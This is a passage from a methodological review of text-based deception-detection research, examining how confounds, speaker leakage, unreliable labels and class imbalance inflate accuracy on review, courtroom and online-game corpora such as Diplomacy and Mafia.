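or 44 per cent, although accuracy rose by only 26.7 percentage points. The figures vary slightly within the paper. For the same comparison among negative reviews it gives both 21.11 and 20.85 per cent, and the accuracies imply the second. The abstract also puts the lower end of the range for all three differences at 87.78 per cent, which is a precision. The accuracy, Soldner and colleagues report in an appendix, is 87.26.

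Comparing the classifier with chance is perhaps more informative. For positive reviews, it beat guessing by about 10 points when only honesty differed and by 38 points when all three things differed, so nearly three-quarters of its apparent skill came from the confounds. For negative reviews, the confounds accounted for a little under half.

Some of the Amazon reviews may be fake. Soldner and colleagues point out that sellers give away products in return for praise, send parcels to random addresses to obtain verified reviews, and take over reviews of other products. They suggest that such fakes could explain why accuracy did not rise when the reviews differed in honesty as well as source. A weak signal of dishonesty may also add little when the classifier can already label most reviews correctly from their source. Hidden fakes are unlikely to explain the 88 per cent accuracy in separating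 two supposedly honest groups, because the classifier was much worse at separating honest reviews from fakes by the same kind of writer. Soldner and colleagues also cannot be certain that the Prolific participants were honest when asked to be.

Even the comparison for honesty alone has some confounds. Owners wrote honest positive reviews about the phone they liked most and fake positive reviews about the phone they liked least, so the two groups are about different phones. The word "iPhone" was more common in the honest ones, which may only mean that many participants liked their iPhones. Among negative reviews, the honest ones referred more to the past and the fake ones more to the present, perhaps because participants had usually got rid of the phones they disliked.

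Ratings differed too. Nearly half of the honest negative reviews (158 of 327) gave three stars, whereas the instructions for fake negative reviews called for one or two stars. The honest ones also had a more positive tone. A classifier could use this difference in severity, which might be why honesty seemed easier to detect in negative reviews. The accuracies of 60 and 70 per cent are probably still somewhat too high as estimates of how well this classifier detects lying.

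### Lies about familiar products and inventions about unfamiliar ones

In *A Tangled Web*, Salvetti, Lowe and Martin (2016) built the Boulder Lies and Truth Corpus to separate lies about products the writer knew from invented reviews of products the writer did not know. Inventing a review means making up details that someone lying about their own phone would know from using it. All the reviews came from Mechanical Turk and were about hotels or electronic products. After 91 poor reviews were removed, the corpus had 451 truthful reviews, 439 lies and 602 inventions.

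Getting people to lie on request was surprisingly difficult. In a pilot, Salvetti and colleagues asked workers to think of a hotel they disliked and praise it, but suspected that some had described a hotel they liked because that takes less effort. In the final version, workers wrote an honest review and then one of the same product with the opposite sentiment, which made it much harder to avoid lying. Other workers could not tell the honest reviews from the false ones. They judged 51 per cent correctly and showed the usual truth bias.

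The main classifier was a version of naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. With single words as its only features, it reached 88 per cent on the reviews of Ott and colleagues. It did much worse on the Boulder corpus:

| Reviews compared | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Truths and inventions | 63.61 |
| Truths and inventions, hotels only | 67.17 |
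| Lies and inventions | 56.83 |
| Lies and inventions, hotels only | 65.14 |
| Truths and lies | 42.71 |
| Truths and lies, positive reviews only | 53.74 |
| Truths and lies, negative reviews only | 66.29 |

Inventions were weakly detectable, but this seems to have little to do with dishonesty. For hotels, the classifier separated inventions from lies almost as well as from truths, although inventions and lies are both deceptive. Salvetti and colleagues attribute the difference to the inventors' having no knowledge of the product and no emotional involvement with it. Some inventors also wrote several reviews (one wrote nine positive hotel reviews), so the classifier may have partly recognised individual writers.

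Classifiers were near chance overall at detecting lies about familiar products, and a second version of naive Bayes got 51.14 per cent. But 42.71 per cent is too far below 50 to be chance with nearly 900 reviews. The likely cause is that each worker wrote a truth and a lie about the same product. The cross-validation command that Salvetti and colleagues print does not keep such pairs together, so one review was often in the training set and the other in the test set. Such leakage usually inflates a score, but here it probably lowered it, because a classifier that has learned to associate a certain camera with a truthful review will tend to label the lie about that camera truthful.

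The two reviews in a pair had opposite sentiments, so no such pairs exist among the positive reviews or among the negative ones. When truths were compared with lies of the same sentiment, accuracy was above chance and, as with the smartphones, higher for negative reviews. However, these comparisons were again between truths about products people liked and lies about products they disliked, or the reverse. Salvetti and colleagues conclude that truths and lies might differ in subtle ways that word counts cannot capture, a possibility their experiment leaves open.

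### Crowdsourced fakes and purchased fakes

Crowdsourced fakes also differ from fakes bought to sell a product, as Fornaciari and colleagues found with book reviews. Their DeRev corpus grew out of a publishing scandal in 2011 and 2012, when newspapers reported that several authors had paid for reviews of their own books, and a professional reviewer, Sandra Parker, described writing them for 10 to 20 dollars each.

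The larger version of DeRev, from 2018, contains 776 reviews labelled fake. Parker wrote some of them, and the rest are five-star reviews of books by four authors who had admitted buying reviews, though some of these could be from genuine fans. The 776 honest reviews are of books unlikely to need paid praise, such as *The Call of the Wild*. Fornaciari and colleagues then commissioned 1,552 crowdsourced fakes, one for each review in the corpus and about the same book. They trained classifiers on different combinations of these reviews, using 150 features of wording, and measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation.

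| Fakes used in training | Task at test | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased | Separate honest reviews from purchased fakes | 89.56 |
| Crowdsourced, about the books with purchased reviews | Separate honest reviews from purchased fakes | 75.77 |
| Crowdsourced, about the books with honest reviews | Separate honest reviews from purchased fakes | 50.84 |
| Purchased and crowdsourced, about the same books | Separate purchased fakes from crowdsourced fakes | 85.89 |

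The score fell from 75.77 to 50.84 per cent even though the classifiers in both rows learned from the same honest reviews and from fakes by the same kind of worker, and only the books had changed. In the higher-scoring experiment, some books had only honest reviews and others only fakes, both in training and at test, so a classifier could do well by identifying the book. This was not possible in the other experiment, where the honest and fake training reviews were about the same books. The classifier there presumably learned to tell crowd workers from Amazon reviewers, which didn't help because all the test reviews came from Amazon.

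The same problem affects the 89.56 per cent figure. DeRev has unusually good evidence about who was lying, but its two classes differ in more than honesty. The most common three-word sequences in the honest reviews include parts of the title *The Call of the Wild*, while those in the purchased fakes include mentions of John Locke, one of the four authors. All but one of the purchased fakes give five stars, compared with 63 per cent of the honest reviews.

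The last row of the table is the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of fake, since the books are the same and both groups are deceptive. The classifier told them apart with 86 per cent accuracy, so crowd workers and the people whom authors had paid wrote quite differently. The task may be part of the reason, since the crowd workers had about five minutes to write at least 750 characters. Their reviews of the honestly reviewed books contain "yes yes yes" 140 times, presumably as padding. Fornaciari and colleagues recommend using crowdsourced fakes only when no other evidence of deception is available.

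### Checks for a new corpus

The best protection is to counterbalance the sources, so that each supplies the same proportion of truths and lies. Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of truths and lies, and one website supplies 90 per cent of the lies and 10 per cent of the truths, while another supplies the rest. A classifier could label 90 per cent of the texts correctly just by identifying the website. If each website supplied half of the truths and half of the lies, the same method would be right only 50 per cent of the time. Products, ratings and topics can be counterbalanced in the same way. Using one source and randomly assigning its writers to tell the truth or lie is often easier, but it usually means collecting instructed lies instead of real ones.

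If a corpus already has two sources, a builder can train a classifier to predict the source using only the honest texts, as Soldner and colleagues did. This requires some honest texts from the source that supplied the lies. For the hotel reviews of Ott and colleagues, a builder could ask Mechanical Turk workers to review hotels where they had really stayed, then test how well a classifier separates their reviews from those on TripAdvisor. If it separates them about as well as it separates truths from lies, the score for lie detection has little value. The builder can also run the finished lie classifier on the workers' honest reviews, and if it labels most of them fake, it is mainly detecting that workers wrote them.

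A third check is to train a classifier on length and punctuation alone. Velutharambath and Klinger found that truths tend to be longer in two corpora of opinion essays, with a correlation of 0.25 between honesty and word count in one of them. In the hotel corpus, with the negative reviews included, honesty has a correlation of 0.24 with the use of full stops. These correlations may look small, but they can be enough for a respectable accuracy. In an evenly divided corpus, a correlation *r* corresponds to a gap between the two class averages of

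*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

standard deviations. For *r* = 0.25 this is 0.52. If the lengths in each class follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off is halfway between the averages, and a text falls on the correct side of it about 60 per cent of the time. This is as good as the result for honesty alone in positive smartphone reviews, and it requires only a word count.

A high score on this check does not prove a confound, because liars may really have less to write. Salvetti and colleagues left a difference in length in their corpus for this reason. Such a difference is more suspicious if the two classes had different length requirements or came from websites whose users have different writing habits. A builder can then discard texts until the lengths match and see how accurate the classifier still is.

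Anyone who merges existing corpora should compare the label counts with the original papers. Velutharambath and Klinger's table lists 1,041 truthful and 451 deceptive reviews for the Boulder corpus, which reverses the two counts. For the 2018 version of DeRev with its crowdsourced reviews, the table lists 1,552 of each, although Fornaciari and colleagues had only 776 honest reviews and commissioned only fake ones. The other 776 "truthful" reviews are apparently crowdsourced fakes. If the labels in the merged data contain the same mistakes as the table, scores on these two corpora are very hard to interpret.

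## Trial testimony: few speakers, uncertain verdicts and leaking identities

People who lie in court risk prison, and no researcher has asked them to lie, so testimony seems to avoid the artificiality of instructed lies. But the courts' decisions are an uncertain guide to which statements were lies, and the recordings in court corpora come from so few people that a classifier can score well by recognising the speakers.

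### The real-life trial corpus

The standard corpus is the Real-life Trial dataset, which Verónica Pérez-Rosas and colleagues published in 2015. It has 121 video clips of about half a minute each, 61 deceptive and 60 truthful, with transcripts. The transcripts total only 8,055 words, or about 66 per clip (Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2022, *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*).

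The clips come from public recordings of trials and police interrogations, and from the website of the Innocence Project, an organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people. The deceptive clips are of two kinds:

- denials by defendants or suspects who turned out to be guilty
- testimony by witnesses in favour of a guilty suspect

The truthful clips are of three kinds:

- witness testimony that police investigations had confirmed
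- answers by a guilty suspect about facts that the police had verified
- statements by people whom a court had later exonerated

### What a verdict establishes

A guilty verdict contradicts the defendant's claim to be innocent, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the testimony is true. In one deceptive transcript that Şen and colleagues print, a man denies any part in a woman's disappearance and then describes a phone call in which he admitted to someone else that he was married. His account of the call may well be true. Lies are often mixed with truth. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025), roughly a thousand people wrote a false version of an event in their own lives, and the typical account was about two-thirds true.

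Verdicts can also be wrong. *Verbal and Nonverbal Clues for Real-life Deception Detection* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015), which describes a sister corpus with similar labelling rules, quotes a man who had been sentenced to forty to sixty years for a crime he did not commit. Under these rules, his denial at the trial would have counted as deceptive until his exoneration and as truthful afterwards. An acquittal doesn't prove honesty either, since the evidence may just have been too weak to convict. And a witness who testifies for a guilty friend may sincerely believe the friend is innocent.

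Şen and colleagues accept that nobody can be certain which clips are truthful, so they gave each speaker a single label based on the trial's outcome. This fits the evidence better but still assumes that the outcome was correct.

Under these rules, lying also overlaps with a person's role in court. Many of the deceptive clips show defendants denying an accusation, while many of the truthful ones show witnesses recounting events. Şen and colleagues found that "not", "no", "any" and "never" pointed to deception, and "was", "had", "started" and "years" to truth. An innocent defendant would also say "no" and "never", so these words may only distinguish denials from accounts of events.

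### Scores on the same 121 clips

The original study trained decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Using only the words, the trees labelled 60.33 per cent of the clips correctly. With manually annotated facial expressions and hand gestures, accuracy rose to 75.20 per cent. A random forest, which combines many such trees, got 50.41 per cent from the words, no better than guessing.

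Later studies report much higher figures. *Can lies be faked?* (Camara, Maul and colleagues, 2022) lists accuracies between 57.4 and 100 per cent for classifiers that used only the video, and describes the method behind the 100 per cent as vague. Krishnamurthy, Majumder and colleagues (*A Deep Learning Approach for Multimodal Deception Detection*, 2018) combined neural networks for video, sound and words. Nguyen, Abri and colleagues (*Deception and Lie Detection Using Reduced Linguistic Features*, 2024) used only the transcripts, and did best with a small neural network that processes each text forwards and backwards.

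| Study | How it divided the data | Words alone (per cent) | Best combination (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 2015 | One clip held out at a time | 60.33 | 75.20 |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Ten folds, split by speaker | 90.24 | 96.14 |
| Şen and colleagues | One speaker held out at a time | 64.41 | 83.05 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Five folds, no mention of speakers | 93.57 | – |

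In a more recent courtroom study, *A deception detection model by using integrated LLM with emotion features*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used RoBERTa to extract emotions from interrogation texts, combined them with facial and action features, and reached 87.50 per cent. The abstract gives no information about the speakers.

### How a speaker's identity leaks

The way a study divides its data matters because some people appear in many clips. Camara and colleagues removed clips that were unsuitable for video analysis, and one person still accounted for 21 of the remaining 110. Suppose that all 21 are deceptive, and that a researcher tests a text classifier on one clip at a time:

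1. The researcher sets aside one of this person's clips and trains on the other 120, which include 20 by the same person.
2. The names of people and places in the case occur in those 20 clips and hardly anywhere else. All 20 have the label "deceptive", so training gives these names weights towards deception.
3. The clip under test mentions the same names, and the classifier correctly labels it deceptive.
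4. The same thing happens with each of the other 20 clips.

If the classifier guesses on the remaining 100 clips, it gets about 50 of them right, for a total of 71 out of 121, or 58.7 per cent. The original text classifier may not have worked this way, but its accuracy of 60.33 per cent amounts to only two more correct clips.

The remedy is to put all of a speaker's clips in the same fold, much as Ott and colleagues did with reviews of the same hotel. A stricter version would keep all the clips from a trial together, because a defendant and a witness in the same case mention the same names.

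*DeepFake Detection with Inconsistent Head Poses* (2021), a study of manipulated images, measured the effect directly by comparing two ways of splitting the data. In one, the people in the test images could also appear in the training images, always with the same label. In the other, no person appeared in both. The overlap raised the detector's AUC by 0.18. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks one class above the other, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking, so 0.18 is more than a third of that range.

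### Unfamiliar speakers

Wu, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Deception Detection in Videos*, noticed that many people in the trial corpus are always truthful or always deceptive, so a classifier could learn to recognise people instead of lies. To prevent this, they kept each person's clips in a single fold. They tested seven types of classifier on 104 of the clips. With transcripts alone, AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Their AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, so guessing would score about 0.52 here. Adding transcripts to the video features left their best video score unchanged at 0.835, while adding both sound and transcripts raised it to 0.877. The words therefore helped very little on unfamiliar speakers, although the video and sound seemed to help a lot.

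Şen and colleagues' result for text is similarly weak. Of their 59 speakers, 35 were truthful, so calling everyone truthful would be right 59.3 per cent of the time. Their best text classifier scored 64.41 per cent, which means it was right about 38 speakers, only three more. They also tried automatic transcripts, which had a word error rate of 60 per cent and included the interviewer's speech. One classifier then scored 71.75 per cent, better than any did with the accurate transcripts. Perhaps the interviewers' questions contained clues about who was lying, but with so few speakers the difference could easily be chance.

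Şen and colleagues also conclude that their system beats people, who averaged 71.79 per cent on the full videos. However, each individual judge's reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/13 (76.92 per cent is 10/13, for example), which would be impossible if the judges had scored all 59 speakers. The human scores seem to be based on only 13 cases, too few for a meaningful comparison.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues are the exception. They report 90.24 per cent from words alone and say they split the folds by speaker. One possible explanation is that information about the test labels leaked into the classifier's input. They first trained a separate network to turn each transcript into 300 numbers, but do not say whether they trained it only on the training speakers. If they also used the labels of the test clips, the numbers could reflect those labels even if the final classifier was not trained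 on the test speakers. They also warn that a model trained on 121 clips can easily overfit.

Even the number of speakers is uncertain. Camara and colleagues report 56, Wu and colleagues 58, and Şen and colleagues 59. If the same person appears twice in one of these speaker lists, a split based on that list could put them in both training and test data.

### Women's clips and men's clips

Splitting the data by speaker doesn't remove differences between groups of speakers. In *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, Mambreyan counted 76 clips of women, 64.5 per cent of them lies, and 45 clips of men, 26.7 per cent of them lies. A classifier that calls every woman a liar and every man honest would be right about 49 lies and 33 truths, or 67.8 per cent of all clips. That accuracy is higher than the original text classifier's, and the rule works just as well on people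 absent from the training data.

Mambreyan, Punskaya and Gunes (2022), in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, trained a classifier to recognise a speaker's sex from movement in the video, then read "female" as "lie" and "male" as "truth". It was right 64.6 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for a classifier trained on the real labels with the same features. The sex classifier had a lower AUC, however (0.593 against 0.693), so sex may not fully explain the other classifier's performance. But when they applied leading techniques to a dataset without this bias, the results were no better than chance. This casts doubt on the good video scores of Wu and colleagues, who used the same kind of movement features.

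Much of the difference between women and men probably comes from speakers who appear in several clips. Women appear in more than three clips each on average, and men in little more than one. Among the 59 speakers in Şen and colleagues' data, 11 of 23 women and 13 of 36 men count as deceptive, a much smaller gap. The rule that women lie and men don't would classify 34 of the 59 speakers correctly, one fewer than calling everyone truthful.

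### How much 121 clips can establish

Even without leakage or bias, a score on so few clips is imprecise. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent cases, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 75 per cent accuracy on 121 clips, the standard error is 0.039 and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 67 to 83 per cent. But clips of the same person are not independent, because a classifier that misclassifies one clip due to the speaker's manner will probably misclassify that speaker's other clips too. Using the 56 speakers as *n* raises the standard error to 0.058 and widens the interval to 64 to 86 per cent. For the original 60.33 per cent accuracy from words alone, the interval is 52 to 69 per cent counting clips and 48 to 73 per cent counting speakers. The second interval includes 50 per cent, so the result is compatible with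 guessing.

Using the number of speakers may still be too optimistic, because it treats a person with 21 clips like a person with one. In the worst case, the classifier gets all of a speaker's clips right or all of them wrong. If speaker *i* has *mᵢ* clips, the effective number of independent cases is then

*n* = (Σ *mᵢ*)² / Σ *mᵢ*²

Camara and colleagues report 110 clips of 51 people, averaging 2.2 clips each with a standard deviation of 3.5. The squared numbers of clips per person therefore add up to about 51 × (2.2² + 3.5²) = 872, and *n* is 110² / 872, or about 14. An accuracy of 75 per cent would then have an interval of roughly 52 to 98 per cent. The right interval is probably somewhere between this extreme and the one calculated for independent clips.

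### Famous defendants and language models

Pre-training is another source of leakage. The corpus includes well-known trials, such as that of Jodi Arias, and a language model's training text may include news coverage of them. The model could then recognise a case from the names in a transcript and use what it learned about the verdict. Splitting the clips by speaker would not prevent this. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) is one study where this is a concern, because it tests large language models on three datasets that include the trial interviews. Replacing names in the transcripts would reduce the risk, though the details of a famous crime may be enough to identify it.

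### Perjury rulings in Italian courts

Fornaciari and Poesio found a better source of labels for DeCour, a corpus of Italian court hearings. The speakers were people whom a court later convicted of false testimony or of calumny, which is knowingly accusing an innocent person. These rulings are about the statements themselves, so they give much more direct evidence of a lie than a murder conviction does. Fornaciari and Poesio labelled individual utterances and trained classifiers to separate false ones from not-false ones using only the words.

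This design also makes a speaker's identity less useful to a classifier, since the same person can supply both false and not-false utterances. Topic may still be a confound. If a witness lies only about one evening, the words describing that evening will appear mostly in lies, so utterances from the same hearing should stay in the same fold.

A later classifier based on BERT reached 71.61 per cent on DeCour, according to Loconte and Kleinberg. How good this result is depends on the share of false utterances in the corpus.

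### Opinions by the same authors

Sharing authors between training and test data can affect a classifier's accuracy even when every author writes both truths and lies. DecOp, a dataset Capuozzo and colleagues published in 2020, contains honest and false opinions on abortion, cannabis, euthanasia, gay marriage and migration. The English part has 2,500 statements, half of them deceptive. Velutharambath and Klinger describe the deceptive statements as the opposite of what the same writers believe. Capuozzo and colleagues reported 63 per cent accuracy within a topic, but 90.1 per cent in what they called an "author-based" split.

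That name could describe two opposite designs. The split may put all of an author's texts in either the training set or the test set, so that every test author is new, or it may test the classifier on authors it already knows from training. In the first case, 90.1 per cent would be an impressive result, perhaps helped by training on all five topics instead of one. In the second, the classifier could use what it has learned about an author's beliefs. For example, if an author honestly supports legal cannabis and euthanasia in the training texts, a test text in the same style that opposes gay marriage is probably a lie, because views on these topics tend to go together. Only the first design would make the 90.1 per cent evidence that the classifier can detect lies by new authors.

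Even then, the classifier could rely on which opinions are popular. If 80 per cent of the writers support gay marriage and everyone writes one honest and one false text about it, then 80 per cent of the supporting texts are honest and 80 per cent of the opposing texts are lies. A program that labels every supporting text honest and every opposing text a lie would be right 80 per cent of the time, even on new authors. The 63 per cent within topics suggests that this shortcut was weak in DecOp, or hard to learn from the roughly 500 English texts on each topic.

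## Online games and conversation: rare lies that depend on context

In some games, players lie to each other to win, and either the rules or the players themselves reveal who deceived whom. Researchers can therefore label lies they didn't ask anyone to tell, without relying on a court or a secret filter. But a single label can cover anything from one remark to weeks of posts, and in some games lies are so rare that a classifier can have high accuracy without detecting any.

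### What each label covers

The table shows three game corpora, with the counts from Velutharambath and Klinger's merged collection.

| Corpus | What one label covers | What decides the label | Items | Deceptive (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafiascum | Everything one player wrote in one game | The player's secret role | 9,676 | 23.1 |
| Diplomacy | One private message | The sender's own report | 17,289 | 5.1 |
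| Box of Lies | One spoken statement | The object being described | 501 | 79.8 |

In Mafia, also called Werewolf, a small group called the Mafia secretly know each other's identities and try to eliminate the other players, who try to identify the Mafia through discussion and votes. For *The Mafiascum Dataset*, De Ruiter and Kachergis (2018) collected 685 games from an internet forum where one "day" of discussion usually lasts two weeks. They merged each player's posts in a game into one document, averaging 3,940 words, and labelled it deceptive if the player belonged to the Mafia.

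The game assigns roles at random, so the same kinds of people write both kinds of document. This removes the main confound in the hotel reviews, but a document's label is weak evidence of whether any particular sentence in it is a lie. A mafioso who correctly recounts yesterday's votes is telling the truth, and much of a "deceptive" document may consist of such sentences. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf games played by language models, warns of the same problem with role labels.

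De Ruiter and Kachergis trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, on 20 hand-picked features and the average of each document's word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words). Its AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 0.29, compared with 0.23 for guessing. The classifier did better on longer documents, with an AUC of 0.55 for those under 1,000 words and 0.65 for those over 5,000. The abstract gives 0.68 for the longer group, but in the detailed results that figure is for documents of 5,000 to 6,999 words. The researchers also tried to classify single posts but soon gave up.

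Newer work labels individual statements instead. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) labels 2,360 utterances from One Night Ultimate Werewolf according to what the speaker knew at the time. The speaker's knowledge matters because players can secretly swap each other's cards, so someone who has unknowingly become a werewolf can sincerely deny being one.

Box of Lies also has labels for individual statements. In this television game, the host and a guest take turns giving a description, and the other player guesses whether it is true. Felix Soldner and two colleagues transcribed 25 videos of the game in 2019. The players guessed correctly in 56 per cent of the 68 rounds, but recognised only 24 per cent of the lies. On equal numbers of truthful and deceptive statements, a random forest classified 62 per cent correctly from the words alone and 65 per cent when it also used facial expressions and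 features of the dialogue. *Multimodal deception detection using automatically extracted acoustic, visual, and lexical features* describes a later system that reached 73 per cent.

The comparison with the players is not quite fair, because the players judged whole rounds while the program judged single statements. The dialogue features also included the number of earlier truthful and deceptive statements, apparently counted from the true labels, which no player could see. The researchers treated a statement as deceptive unless it described the object accurately, and one of their examples of a deceptive statement is a question, "Ever heard of a boy band called Backstreet Boys?"

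Diplomacy has perhaps the best labels of the three. Seven players each control a country, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. For a corpus published in 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues had players in 12 games mark each message they sent as truthful or a lie, and each message they received as believable or suspicious. The truth-or-lie label therefore comes from the sender, the only person who knows what they believed. This label can still miss deception, because the instructions defined lying as saying something one knows to be false. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) points out that some top players deceive on purpose without saying anything untrue.

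### The accuracy of finding no lies

The RoBERTa classifier that Velutharambath and Klinger trained on Diplomacy apparently learned to call everything honest. It had an accuracy of 0.95 but found no lies. The same happened on Mafiascum, where its accuracy was 0.77, the share of truthful documents.

Such a program is hard to beat on accuracy. A program that calls everything honest is right about all the honest texts, or TN + FP in the notation of the first section, while a classifier that flags some texts is right about TP + TN. The classifier is therefore more accurate only if

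TP > FP

which means that more than half of its accusations must be correct. Suppose a classifier catches half of the 887 lies in Diplomacy and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest messages. It flags about 444 lies and 820 honest messages, so its accuracy is 92.7 per cent, lower than the 94.9 per cent for flagging nothing. Yet it would be much more useful to a player.

The same arithmetic helps explain why RoBERTa found no lies. A classifier with two labels normally flags a text only if it estimates that the text is more likely to be a lie than not. Honest messages in Diplomacy outnumber lies by 18.5 to 1, so to be flagged, a message has to contain evidence that is more than 18.5 times as common in lies as in truths. In Mafiascum the ratio is only 3.3 to 1, but the documents are long. RoBERTa can process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, about a tenth of the average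 document, so it probably never processed most of what the players wrote.

Lowering the threshold, or training on equal numbers of lies and truths, would make the classifier flag more texts as lies, but the wording would be no more informative about which texts are lies.

### What a single message leaves out

In one Diplomacy game, France lied to Austria by writing, "I am worried about a steamroller Russia Turkey alliance". Austria believed the message, and a program that read only that message classified it as truthful. The program detected the lie when it was also given the preceding question, which was about whether Austria and Turkey were cooperating.

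Peskov and colleagues gave their program two kinds of context: the earlier messages between the two players, and the balance of power, measured as the difference in their points. If Italy has seven points and Germany has two, a message from Italy to Germany gets a value of five. This might help because a strong player may feel freer to lie to a weak neighbour. The program was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text in order and carries information forward. The researchers trained it on nine games, tuned it on one more, and tested it on the other two.

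With both kinds of context, the network had a macro F1 of 0.580, almost the same as the recipients' 0.581. None of the other models tested scored above 0.566, and calling every message honest would score 0.478. Context therefore helped, but neither the network nor the recipients were good at the task. Of the 207 lies in the test games, the network caught 38 and the recipients caught 42.

Together the program and the recipients caught 70 lies, about a third of the total. Only 10 of these were caught by both, so they seem to have relied on different evidence. The program did better with vague excuses and grand promises about the future, while recipients did better when they could check a claim with a third player, whose messages the program could not read. Neither caught the remaining 137 lies, many of which were short and unremarkable.

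A player's later moves are also evidence of a lie, but they don't establish what the player believed when sending the message. If Italy promises to support an attack and then joins the defenders, Italy may have lied, or meant the promise and later changed its mind. This evidence also comes too late to warn the recipient.

### Comparing an offer with the board

A detector can instead estimate what the sender would gain by breaking a promise. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, did this with the help of CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy-playing program, which can estimate how good a position is for each player. Their method first translates a message into a proposal, in which player *j* asks player *i* to make the moves *âᵢ* and promises to make the moves *âⱼ*. Let *aᵢ* be what *i* would otherwise have done, *aⱼ* what *j* might do instead of keeping the promise, and *u*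 a player's expected future reward. The method then computes three values:

Bait = *uᵢ*(*âᵢ*, *âⱼ*) − *uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *âⱼ*)

Switch = *uᵢ*(*âᵢ*, *âⱼ*) − *uᵢ*(*âᵢ*, *aⱼ*)

Edge = *uⱼ*(*âᵢ*, *aⱼ*) − *uⱼ*(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*)

Bait is what the victim expects to gain by accepting the offer, switch is what the victim loses if the sender breaks the promise, and edge is how much more the sender gains from betrayal if the victim accepts. Suppose accepting is worth 10 to the victim if the sender is honest and 4 if not, while refusing an honest offer is worth 7. The bait is 3 and the switch is 6. If betrayal is worth 12 to the sender when the victim accepts and 8 otherwise, the edge is 4. An offer with high values for all three is probably deceptive.

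A small neural network then combines these values with BERT's representation of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this method on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. They compared it with the network by Peskov and colleagues and with Llama 3.1, a general language model to which they gave the message, the state of the board and CICERO's predicted moves. The last row of the table follows from the share of lies.

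| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 for lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message and game values | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3.1, asked directly | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Network with earlier messages and power | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.207 |
| Calling every message a lie | 0.080 | 1.000 | 0.148 |

Llama flagged nearly half of all messages and was hardly better than calling everything a lie. The new method flagged only 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, but 20 messages are too few to measure precision accurately. On a larger collection of games involving both people and CICERO, its precision was 0.73, as judged by reviewers who compared the senders' promises with their moves. This standard counts some broken promises as lies even if the sender meant to keep them.

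The method also misses most lies. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal it could translate into moves. Much of what it detects is a bad deal rather than deceptive wording, so it needs a program that can estimate what each side stands to gain. Such estimates are available for a board game, but hardly for a hotel review or a witness statement.

Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *PU-Lie*, also combined the text of Diplomacy messages with game information, such as the season and changes in score. They treated the messages marked honest as unlabelled, so that training would concentrate on the known lies. Their model had the highest macro F1 of the seven compared, at 0.60, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.55. Calling every message honest would give about 0.49 on the whole corpus, so several of the other models had learned almost nothing. The 0.60 is slightly higher than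 the recipients' 0.581, but the two may not be comparable, because the recipients' score comes from two particular games and Kuwar and colleagues don't explain how they divided the messages for testing.

### Earlier chat in hidden-role games

More context can raise accuracy without helping a program find lies. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) tested this on 2,384 messages from Avalon, a secret-role game in which players on both sides have reasons to lie. About 82 per cent of the messages were truthful. When the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash could read all of a game's earlier chat, its accuracy rose from 0.378 to 0.695, but its balanced accuracy rose only from 0.520 to 0.525.

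When Gemini was given the earlier chat, it went from calling most messages lies to calling most of them honest, and was about as bad at telling them apart as before. This can be worked out from these figures. If *t* is the share of truths that Gemini recognised and *d* the share of lies, accuracy is 0.82*t* + 0.18*d* and balanced accuracy is (*t* + *d*)/2. Solving the two equations gives *t* = 0.30 and *d* = 0.74 without the earlier chat, and *t* = 0.79 and *d* = 0.26 with it.

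Clay and colleagues also trained RoBERTa and a support vector machine on Mafia games from *Putting the Con in Context* (2022), with everything a mafioso wrote labelled deceptive. On Avalon, both had an accuracy of 0.82, the same as calling every message truthful. Labelling errors may be part of the difficulty, since the researchers report struggling to label the messages accurately.

Context seems more useful for identifying a player's role. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4-Turbo read 28 of the same Mafia games between people and name the two mafiosi. It named at least one correctly 59 per cent of the time on average, compared with 40 per cent for random guessing. Its success rate rose from 46 per cent after the first day to 74 per cent after the third.

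Part of that rise has nothing to do with language. The Mafia kill one of their opponents each night, so a guesser can rule out the victims. In a game with ten players and two mafiosi, two players chosen at random include a mafioso 38 per cent of the time. Ruling out the victims of the first two nights raises this to 46 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo did much better, but it could also read the other players' accusations and see their votes. Its score shows that a whole conversation contains evidence about who is in the Mafia, which is easier to work out than which of their messages are lies.

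### Whether permitted lies resemble other lies

Everyone who plays these games knows that the others may lie. Bargainers know something similar about each other, and *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* argues that a bluff in bargaining need not be wrong, because neither side has invited the other to trust it. A bluff can still be a lie, since the speaker asserts something they don't believe. Permission to lie matters to a classifier only if it changes how people word what they say.

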